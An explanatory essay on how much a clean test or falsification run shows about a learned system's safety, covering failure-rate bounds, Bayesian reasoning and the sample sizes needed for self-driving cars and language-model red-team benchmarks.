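# What finding no counterexample shows about a learned system

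## What is being claimed when a search finds no violation?

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data, such as a neural network that helps to drive a car or a language model that answers questions. Before anyone relies on such a system, engineers usually try to make it fail. They write a specification, which is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do, and then search for a violation (or counterexample), which is an input or run on which the system breaks the specification. A violation shows that the system has a fault, and anyone who doubts it can replay the run. Very often the search finds no violation, and this outcome is called a null result. How much confidence a null result justifies is an old question in software engineering, statistics and the philosophy of science, and the answer depends heavily on the claim it is used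 to support.

Suppose a car's emergency-braking controller uses a neural network to detect vehicles ahead in images from a front camera, and brakes when a collision looks close. The specification forbids collisions, so the distance to the vehicle ahead must stay above zero throughout each drive. Engineers test the controller in 10,000 simulated drives, choosing the speed, starting distance, position of the other car and lighting at random each time. No drive ends in a collision.

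Someone could use that log to support any of three claims:

- No violation exists. On no combination of speed, distance and camera images does the car collide.
- Violations are rare. When drives occur with certain stated probabilities, the failure rate (the probability that one drive ends in a collision) lies below some number.
- This search found none. These 10,000 drives, in this simulator, with this collision detector, contained no collision.

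### What evidence each claim needs

The claim that this search found no violation follows almost directly from the log, but it still depends on the detector. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees from testing cover only the kinds of failure that the checker can recognise. If the simulator ignores contact with a wing mirror, a record of 10,000 drives without a collision rules out only other kinds of collision in those drives.

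To claim that violations are rare, the engineers must also state the test distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the tester draws inputs, and they must draw the drives independently. If they do both, 10,000 drives without a violation put the failure rate on the simulator's mix of drives below roughly 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. To apply that bound to real roads, they must separately argue that the test distribution resembles the operational distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur when the system is in use.

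The claim that no violation exists needs a different kind of evidence, either a test of every input or a proof that covers all inputs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers can formally verify properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

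It is tempting to treat "no violation exists" as merely the extreme case of "violations are rare". Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, showed why the two do different work. Let $P_{perf}$ be the probability that a program has no faults at all, and let $\theta$ be its failure rate if it does have faults. The probability that it gets through $T$ independent executions without failing is then

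$$P_{surv}(T) = P_{perf} + (1 - P_{perf})(1-\theta)^T.$$

Someone who has only a bound on the failure rate must set $P_{perf}$ to zero, and the remaining term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. One of their examples is a critical system in a car. A million cars making 300 trips a year for 10 years make 3 billion trips. At a failure rate of one in a billion trips, far lower than 10,000 drives could demonstrate, the chance that the fleet has no failures is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. A justified 90% probability that the system has no faults would make that chance at least 90%, however many trips the cars made.

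Being 99% sure that a program has no faults gives no idea how badly it behaves if it does have one. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket was released with a defect that was certain to lose the mission, and a single realistic test is enough to reveal a defect like that. They consider claims of no faults plausible mainly where a program is extremely simple and heavily checked, or where the claim covers a few specific failures that someone has proved or rigorously checked cannot happen. A controller that depends on a large vision network is far from meeting the first condition, and meeting the second would take a proof that nobody currently has a general way to produce.

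### Dijkstra's remark

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of such integers, about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, and one multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take about 11,400 years (Dijkstra's own figure is "more than 10,000"). A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded, in what is now the best-known sentence on this subject, that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

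Of the three claims, this is true only of the claim that no violation exists. One collision shows that violations exist, but the claim that none exist covers every input, and any untested input might produce a collision. There are exceptions even here. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough, and that a test does settle the inputs it covers. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, allow for exhaustive testing by saying that no *non-exhaustive* procedure can prove the absence of faults.

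The remark does not apply to the claim that violations are rare, because that claim is about a proportion, and samples give evidence about proportions, with a risk of error that the tester can state in advance. Even if the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, there can still be a great many violating inputs. The remark also does not apply to the claim that this search found no violation, which is a report about the past.

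So Dijkstra's sentence does not make clean tests worthless. He proposed taking the mechanism's structure into account instead of treating it as a black box, so that one argument could cover all cases. Whether a learned system has any structure that would support such an argument is a harder question.

### Searching for a collision on purpose

Random drives are a slow way to find violations. Falsification instead uses optimisation to search for an input that violates a formal specification, moving at each step towards runs that come closer to failure. This requires a number that measures how close a run came. For specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, engineers use a quantity called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the specification with some margin and negative when the run violates it.

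Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for a simulated emergency-braking system much like the one above. Their inputs were a speed between 0 and 40 mph, a distance between 0 and 60 metres, and any colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. There are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ such pictures, a number with more than 4.3 million digits, so the search had to avoid most of them. It went in stages:

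1. They replaced the image classifier with an imaginary one that is always right and mapped the speeds and distances at which the car still avoids a collision. Then they did the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. Only where the two maps differ can a mistake by the real network matter.
2. They studied the real network separately, on generated road scenes that varied in three ways: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. From 1,000 sampled scenes they built a rough map of where the network failed to see the car.
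3. They took scenes from the overlap of those regions and ran them through the complete system.

At 25 mph and 40 metres, with the other car in the middle of a dim road, the simulation returned a robustness of −24.60, which meant a collision. Other candidates were harmless. At 28 mph and 50 metres, for example, the robustness was 9.93, so the specification held.

The procedure stops when it finds a counterexample or runs out of resources, and Dreossi and colleagues write that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". If resources run out first, the null result on its own establishes only that this search found no counterexample. It gives no failure rate, because the search targeted situations where failure seemed likely without accounting for how often such drives occur. Corso and colleagues accordingly treat falsification and the estimation of failure probability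 as separate tasks. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure without exploring others, so even a successful falsifier is a poor guide to how many kinds of failure exist.

Still, when a good falsifier finds no violation, the result seems to provide some evidence, perhaps more than 10,000 random drives would. Explaining why requires a principle that applies to both kinds of test.

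### Would the search have found it?

A null result is evidence of safety to the degree that the search would probably have found a violation had there been one.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a version of this for science in general in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She says a claim has passed a severe test only if the test "probably would have found flaws, were they present". If a method had little or no ability to find flaws, agreement between data and claim is "bad evidence, no test". Her opening example is a model built at Duke University to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. According to a whistleblower, its developers had dropped over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best in cross-validation, which is meant to check a model on data not used to build it. The model passed, but when researchers elsewhere kept training data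 and test data apart, it predicted no better than chance.

The likelihood ratio quantifies the principle. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe, so values well below 1 favour safety. Suppose the braking controller either has one particular flaw, such as failing to detect a car in the middle of a dim road, or has no flaw. A flawless controller gives a null result every time, provided the collision detector raises no false alarms, so the denominator is 1.

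Two searches that find no violation can produce identical logs and still differ greatly as evidence. Suppose the first would expose a flaw 1 time in 100. If the flaw is there, this search still finds nothing 99 times in 100, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 1 = 0.99. An engineer who began by thinking the flaw as likely as not, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 0.99 to 1, a probability of 49.7%, which is almost no change. If the second search would expose the flaw 9 times in 10, its likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the same engineer should drop to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%.

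The conclusion also depends on how likely the engineer thought the flaw was before the search. If it had seemed 90% likely, the stronger search would still leave it at about 47% (odds of 9 to 1 become 0.9 to 1). Bertolino and Strigini criticise classical confidence levels for ignoring how likely the program was to be faulty in the first place.

The chance that the 10,000 random drives would reveal a flaw depends on how often that flaw causes a collision. If it causes one in every million drives, the chance of at least one collision in the series is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 1%. If it causes one in about every 4,300 drives, the chance is 90%. For an adaptive search, in which each test depends on the results of earlier ones, no formula gives this chance, so someone has to measure how often the search finds violations in systems known to contain them.

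People often skip this step. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer, a tool that tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, is used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much fuzzing was enough nor how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

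The philosopher Elliott Sober notes that if observing something is evidence against a hypothesis, failing to observe it must be evidence for that hypothesis. So if a collision would count against the controller, the lack of one has to count in its favour, even if only slightly. But Sober also invokes the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use the logically stronger description of what they saw, and that description may support a different conclusion. "No collision" is the weak description of the 10,000 drives, because the engineers also have the stopping distances. If the car stopped with centimetres to spare in 300 of those drives, the full log might well count against the controller.

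Mayo would probably object to this arithmetic. Mayo (2026) argues that Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios of this general type, depend only on the probability of the data under two hypotheses and not on the method's error probabilities, so they can favor a claim even when little has been done to rule out its flaws. The objection is strong if the engineers compute their ratio from 10,000 clean drives and don't mention a batch with three collisions that they discarded as a simulator glitch. It seems much weaker if "the result" means the outcome of the whole procedure, including the discards and the stopping rule. The probability that the whole procedure reports no violation on an unsafe system is its miss rate, which is an error probability in Mayo's sense.

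### What is different about learned systems

The reasoning so far applies to any controller, learned or not. It depends mainly on the probability that a search would have found the flaw, and training makes that probability much harder to judge.

A tester can read the source code of an ordinary program. A hand-written rule such as "brake if the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds" divides the inputs into two cases, and a sensible tester tries both and then tests many values near the boundary. Dijkstra wanted people to use this structure. A vision network has no comparable code to read. It is a long list of weights that applies the same layers of arithmetic to every image, and no line of code separates dim roads from bright ones. The difference is one of degree, because ordinary software can also change behaviour abruptly between tested cases, though a programmer can often see in the source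 code where it does. Böhme reports an argument by the computer scientist John Rushby that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software is discontinuous, which leaves little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that modern statistics can estimate what remains undiscovered without assuming continuity.

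In the braking study, robustness jumped in unexpected places. At 27 mph and 45 metres, with the other car in the middle of a dim road, it was −23.86. When Dreossi and colleagues moved only the other car, to the right-hand side of the scene, robustness rose to 9.09 and there was no collision. AlexNet, the network tested, tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in between, perhaps because it had seen too few such pictures in training. Moving the car is a fairly large change to the picture, but the same paper cites work showing that tiny, deliberate alterations can also make well-trained networks misclassify an image with high confidence. A second network, Inception-v3, did better overall but had an isolated failure surrounded by correct answers, so a tester who sampled only the neighbouring scenes could reasonably have concluded that the region was safe.

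Specifications also cover only part of what matters. "No collision" is easy to check, but a car that never moves satisfies it. So does a car that brakes hard for shadows, unless the simulation includes traffic behind it. Writing a specification for the network itself is harder. Dreossi and colleagues remark that there is no consensus on a formal definition of correctness for a machine-learning component, and nobody can specify in pixels what counts as a car. Checking the whole vehicle avoids that problem and is often the better test. For example, Inception-v3's isolated mistake had no effect because it concerned a car less than 5 metres away, where the system relied on radar and did not use the camera.

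Retraining can also make earlier test results less relevant. When a programmer changes three lines of an ordinary program, a colleague can often work out which cases the change affects and rerun those tests. A training update may shift every weight in a network, including those behind behaviour that nobody meant to change. The 10,000 drives without a violation tested the old weights, so they are evidence about the new controller only as far as someone can argue that the two behave alike. The most direct way to show that is to run the drives again.

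## How small a failure rate can clean random tests establish?

Suppose the engineers run the 10,000 drives again on the retrained controller and again see no collision. A short calculation then bounds the failure rate at roughly 3 in 10,000, without taking account of how the controller works. Establishing a failure rate acceptable for a car by this calculation alone would take far more clean drives, so much of the argument about random testing is about what else people may add to it.

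### The calculation

Let $p$ be the failure rate on the test distribution. A single drive avoids a collision with probability $1-p$. If the drives are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them avoid one is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of 10,000 clean drives has a probability of about 0.005%, so the engineers can practically rule that rate out. At 1 in 100,000 the probability is about 90%, and a clean record gives them almost no reason to doubt that rate. The 95% confidence bound is the rate in between at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

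$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $np \approx -\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Rounding this gives $p_{95} \approx 3/n$, the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence the constant is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.605$, so the bound is about $4.6/n$. In violations per million tests, the bounds are:

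| Clean tests | Exact 95% bound | $3/n$ | Exact 99% bound | $4.6/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 5,744 (1 in 174) | 5,769 | 8,817 | 8,846 |
| 2,100 | 1,426 (1 in 701) | 1,429 | 2,191 | 2,190 |
| 10,000 | 299.5 (1 in 3,339) | 300 | 460.4 | 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.996 (1 in 334,000) | 3 | 4.605 | 4.6 |

The sizes 520 and 2,100 come from two public test sets for language models, AdvBench (520 adversarial prompts) and a subset of SafetyBench (2,100 multiple-choice questions). Kaur gives the same upper bounds on the failure rate, 1 in 174 and 1 in 701.

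Raising confidence in a given bound on the failure rate from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

### What the tests have to be like

The formula holds only if the drives are independent. If the simulator picks a road and then runs fifty nearly identical drives on it, those fifty give much less evidence than fifty separate draws, and the true bound is higher than $3/n$. The engineers must also fix $n$ in advance, or use a stopping rule that allows for checking the results along the way.

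The test distribution must stay fixed, and it must be the one the claim is about. Even a small mismatch can matter, as Ladkin (2015) shows in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of input values, in which the normal function routinely fails. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no such input. If a client's inputs matched those records except that this combination occasionally occurred, the software would occasionally fail, however long its clean history. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

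The system must also stay the same throughout testing. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours while its developers fix each defect. Neither program then has a known defect, but Daniels and Tudor would expect another 10,000 hours to expose more defects in the repaired one. Repairing a program or retraining a network changes the system, so the count of failure-free tests has to start again.

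The test must also detect violations when they happen. If the collision detector catches only a fraction $d$ of collisions, a log with no recorded collisions bounds $dp$, and the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(dn)$. A detector that catches 60% of collisions raises the bound from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Ladkin asks for perfect detection, including of failures masked by other failures. For language models, the judge's rule also helps define the failure rate, because a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will count more violations, as Kaur notes.

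### What "95% confidence" means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to assess self-driving cars, defines 95% confidence in a bound to mean that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This limits how often the test would pass a system whose failure rate is above the bound, but it does not give the probability that this particular controller's failure rate is below it.

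People often mistake confidence for the probability that a claim is true. Ladkin, for example, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the property holds. Suppose a supplier submits 100 controllers, of which 90 collide once in every 1,000 drives on average and 10 never collide. Each goes through 2,995 random drives, just enough to support "below 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence if none ends in a collision. About 5% of the 90 bad controllers, or 4.5 on average, finish without a collision, as do all 10 good ones. The claim is therefore false for 4.5 of the 14.5 controllers with a clean record, or 31%, even though the test passes only 5% of the bad controllers.

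Turning a clean record into a probability about this controller requires the equivalent of the 90 and the 10. In Bayesian statistics this is a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before any test. Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results to give a posterior distribution. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds $b$ is then $(1-b)^{n+1}$, so the 95% posterior bound equals the classical bound for $n+1$ clean tests. The misreading may persist because it gives nearly the right number under this prior. But few engineers would accept a uniform prior for a braking controller they had built, because it makes a crash rate above 90% as likely as one below 10%.

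### The same bound on a failed search for a repair

The calculation applies to any random search that finds nothing, whatever it was looking for. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply a bound of this kind to a search for a repair. They start from a neural-network controller that has violated its specification in a standard simulated task. The specification requires a weak car in a valley to reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps by rocking back and forth, and the controller doesn't get it there in time.

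To find out whether the controller is to blame, they divide the car's possible positions and velocities into 252 cells and the control signal into 20 levels. A controller is then a table that assigns one level to each cell, and there are $20^{252}$ such tables, a number with 328 digits. They draw tables uniformly at random, simulate each one, and stop at the first that gets the car up the hill.

If $N$ tables in a row fail, their Theorem 3 puts a limit on the share of tables that would work. The proof uses the Wilson score interval, a standard approximate confidence interval for a proportion. With no successes in $N$ draws, its upper end is

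$$\frac{z^2}{N+z^2},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Setting this equal to $p$ and solving gives $N = (1/p - 1)z^2$. For $p = 0.001$ that is $999 \times 3.8415 = 3{,}837.6$, so 3,838 failed tables. The exact bound needs only 2,995. Wilson's interval allows for error at both ends, although with zero successes only the upper end can be wrong. After 3,838 failures the chance of having missed a 1-in-1,000 share is $0.999^{3838}$, about 2.1%, so the theorem errs on the safe side.

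Lu and colleagues take such a failure to suggest that the cause of the violation lies elsewhere, perhaps in the environment or another component. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its bound applies to tables drawn uniformly. Most of those tables specify unrelated controls in neighbouring cells, unlike any controller an engineer would build. A sensible repair could therefore be easy for a person to find but extremely rare among them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a fraction of $10^{-6}$ of $10^{20}$ possibilities is still $10^{14}$. The question did not arise in their experiment, because the sampling found three working tables.

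### How rare is too rare for a benchmark?

Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint by a single author, applies the arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to draw harmful answers from a language model. Kaur works with the likelihood ratio. The unsafe model gives a harmful answer at rate $p_u$ and the acceptable one at $p_s = r p_u$, with $r = 0.5$ in the main examples, so the acceptable model does harm half as often. A clean sheet over $n$ independent prompts has the likelihood ratio

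$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts, no failures, and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for the unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 for the safe one, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the probability that it is unsafe at about 44%.

Setting $\Lambda_0$ to a chosen factor $\tau$ and solving for $n$ gives approximately $-\ln\tau / [p_u(1-r)]$. The exact version of the formula gives these numbers of clean prompts, all of which agree with Kaur's:

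| Harm rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts can cut the odds that a model is unsafe tenfold for a kind of harm that an unsafe model commits once in 100 prompts, but can do very little for one it commits once in 10,000. Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts and solves the formula for the harm rate. The boundary is $0.693 / (100{,}000 \times 0.5) = 1.39 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 72,000. If the unsafe model's harm rate is lower than that, no clean benchmark within the limit can halve the odds. For such categories, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and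 rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliable figures for the rates.

The theorem is sound, but the exact boundary depends on choices that others could make differently. A laboratory that could run 10 million independent prompts would move it to about 1 in 7.2 million, although paraphrases of the same few requests would not count as independent. The choice of comparison model also matters. A tenfold cut at 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 clean prompts in the table, which uses a model half as harmful, but would take 2,302 against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

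Kaur also asks when one harmful answer in $n$ prompts is stronger evidence than none. The likelihood ratio for exactly one is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For 520 prompts and an unsafe model with a harm rate $p_u$ of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for a single harm is 1.54. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, as the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Observing a single harm gives 0.625 bits, and observing none gives 0.375. The two are equal at $p_u \approx \ln(1/r) / [2n(1-r)]$, which is $0.693/520 = 1.33 \times 10^{-3}$, or 1 in 750, for 520 prompts and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts. When $p_u$ is below this threshold, observing one harm is stronger evidence than observing none.

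Kaur's summary for harm rates above the crossing rate is easy to misread. If the unsafe model's harm rate $p_u$ is 1 in 100, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one (3.78 bits against 2.77). But both results favor the acceptable model. The unsafe model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and the acceptable one 2.6, so finding only one gives a likelihood ratio of 0.15 (unsafe to acceptable). As Kaur notes further on, a single harmful answer counts against the model only when $p_u$ is below about 1 in 375, twice the crossing rate.

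### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Long before language models, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and, separately, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that the failure rates expected of the most critical software were too low to demonstrate statistically. The best-known target, from American civil aviation, is that a catastrophic failure should have a probability "on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less" per flight-hour (quoted in Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*). By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the software. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries, during which the software could not change.

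Even less strict targets require long tests. In Ladkin's table, claiming fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at 95% confidence takes 300 million clean hours. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets the figure ten times higher for the top safety level because it uses the strictest failure rate in that level's range.

Testing two separately written versions of a program to 1 failure in 100,000 demands each establishes a joint failure rate of 1 in 10 billion only if the versions fail independently, because only then can their rates be multiplied. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs were individually very reliable, yet failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. From the same data, Hatton later estimated that three versions with majority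 voting would be 5 to 9 times better than a single version. That improvement is useful in some systems, but it is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 implied by multiplying the rates.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its makers would need $2.996 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the bound would have been 15 deaths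 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. That mileage figure is now six years old and does not reflect any fleet's current total. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so a fleet would need correspondingly fewer miles to show that its crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

Records of real driving also come to include failures. A bound can still be computed after a failure, so Daniels and Tudor are too strict when they write that the mathematical models require testers to observe none. With one death in the record, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of seeing none or one is 5%, which occurs at $np \approx 4.74$. The required distance rises from 275 to about 435 million miles. Changing the car in response to the crash, however, restarts the count.

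### Counting evidence from before the tests

Zhao and colleagues ask how much of this driving engineers could avoid by using what they already knew about the car. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify a prior that detailed. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few statements that an engineer might be able to defend. One is the failure rate $\varepsilon$ that the developers aimed for, with a probability $\theta$ that they achieved it. Another is a lower limit on any car's failure rate, since, for example, a tyre can always burst on a motorway. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

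For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ at $\varepsilon$ and all the remaining doubt just above $p$, the rate the engineers want to claim. A car there is bad enough to make the claim false and, among such cars, the hardest for testing to expose. The number of clean miles needed for 95% posterior confidence is then approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln[19(1-\theta)/\theta]}{p - \varepsilon}.$$

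Zhao and colleagues take $p$ as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ as a hundredth of that. If $\theta$ is 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and the formula requires 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the logarithm is 5.14 and the requirement is 476 million miles. RAND's figure corresponds to a $\theta$ of just under one half. At a $\theta$ of 0.95 the formula requires zero miles, because the 95% confidence was already there before testing.

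Suppose the developers were 90% confident that the car met their target, but they were wrong and it kills people at exactly the human rate. It has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death and a 47% chance of driving 69 million. A car that kills at twice the human rate passes the longer test 1 time in 400 and the shorter one more than 1 time in 5. The method is conservative about everything except $\theta$, so a regulator who accepts the shorter test is mostly relying on the evidence behind $\theta$. Testing also can't establish a rate below the developers' target, $\varepsilon$, because nothing in the prior supports a lower one.

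A single death raises the required mileage much more than in the classical calculation. Applying the same theorem with $\theta = 0.9$ and one death gives about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 69 million for no deaths. This is because, after one death, the worst-case prior gives a car that met its target a failure rate at the floor of $10^{-15}$ per mile, which makes a death nearly impossible unless the car missed its target.

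The approach can also be used to estimate how much testing a retrained system needs. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the new version losing the direct 90% confidence that it meets the target and keeping only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one.

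Strigini and Povyakalo take the same approach to the probability that a system has no faults at all, the $P_{perf}$ of Bertolino and Strigini's formula. They show that the worst case for the remaining probability is a single failure rate $q$. After $n$ clean demands, the chance of getting through $n$ more is then

$$\frac{P_{perf} + (1-P_{perf})(1-q)^{2n}}{P_{perf} + (1-P_{perf})(1-q)^{n}}.$$

If $q$ is large, the first $n$ demands would have exposed the fault, and if it is tiny, the next $n$ will probably go well too, so the worst value is in between. For $P_{perf} = 0.5$ it is about $0.88/n$. After 10,000 clean drives, that means one failure in about 11,300 drives, and the chance of 10,000 more clean drives is 83%. For $P_{perf} = 0.9$ the chance is 97%. Neither figure requires knowing how the failure rate is distributed if there are faults.

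A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to overconfidence. Suppose someone gives the system a 50% chance of being faultless and, if it isn't, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, but a few clean drives make such high failure rates very unlikely. After 10,000 clean drives, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is 99.995% under this prior, compared with 83% in the worst case. The figure is so high because the uniform prior gives very little weight to faults that cause about one failure in 10,000 drives.

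Strigini and Povyakalo suggest justifying a high probability of faultlessness with the record of earlier products from the same process, or with verification steps known to catch a certain share of faults. Since nobody can be certain that the earlier products were faultless either, they also show how to make the argument with "very nearly faultless" instead. For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues look to the simple safety subsystems around the learned parts, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle. A monitor like this may need no machine learning, in which case ordinary verification methods apply to it. This seems to be the right place to look, but it does not help with violations the monitor cannot detect.

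A single failure caused by a design fault reduces $P_{perf}$ to zero and invalidates most of the argument. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches how people respond when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to withdraw it and look for the fault. An organisation that relies on the method should still decide beforehand how it will respond to such a failure.

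### Does software have a failure rate at all?

Daniels and Tudor object to using failure rates for software. Metal corrodes and fatigues, so mechanical parts fail at rates that engineers can measure. Software does neither, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur exactly. They would therefore put a program's reliability at either 1 or 0. Industry standards disagree about this. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, while DO-178C, which covers airborne software, does not allow developers to treat its software levels as failure rates.

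They give two examples that seem to count against the rule of three. In the first, a program adds 1 to a counter on each run. The counter wraps round to zero after 65,535, and the output is then wrong. The first 65,535 runs are all correct, so the rule gives a bound of about 1 failure in 22,000 runs, but the next run is certain to fail. The second program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule would have given a bound of about 1 failure in 11,700 hours, and the program would have failed the next day.

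The standard reply comes from Ladkin and Littlewood (2016), whom Daniels and Tudor quote. They accept that software fails systematically, but say that there is "uncertainty about when a program will receive an input" that makes it fail. On this view, the inputs that cause a violation are fixed, and the randomness is in which inputs the program receives, just as drawing balls from a bag is random even though no ball changes colour. The failure rate is the total probability, under the operational distribution, of the inputs that cause a violation.

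This reply answers the objection in principle, because both examples break the assumption of independent draws. Each run of the counter program starts where the last one finished, and four years of consecutive hours are not a random sample of the dates on which a program might run. If the testers had started the second program on independent random dates, each with a 1 in 1,461 chance of being a leap day, 4,376 starts would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. In practice, Daniels and Tudor still have a point, because testers may not know that a program depends on the date, and they could not learn this from the clean record.

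Ladkin defends statistical evaluation but limits its use quite narrowly. The method suits software that returns to a known starting state after each demand, such as some protection systems in nuclear power plants. Software that carries its state forward needs a different unit of trial. For an operating system, Ladkin suggests one complete run from start-up to shutdown, and concludes that the evaluation is then close to infeasible because no sequence of inputs that long ever occurs twice. This conclusion seems too strict. Random drives don't repeat either, and the statistics require only that future runs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, not that they be identical. Showing this is still hard for an operating system, yet IEC 61508's annex calls operating systems a particularly appropriate use of the method.

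The simulated braking drives meet Ladkin's condition, provided the simulator resets everything between them. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the only randomness is in which drives come up. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single prompt can have a failure rate between 0 and 1. Kaur cites the published model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, whose testers sampled five responses to each prompt. On one of the prompts they flagged, the model went wrong in about half of the responses. If testers draw each prompt at random from the test distribution and take a single response to it, each test samples both kinds of randomness. After $n$ clean tests, the $3/n$ bound then applies to the chance that a random prompt gets a harmful answer.

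## How do statistical model checking and sequential tests decide when enough has been run?

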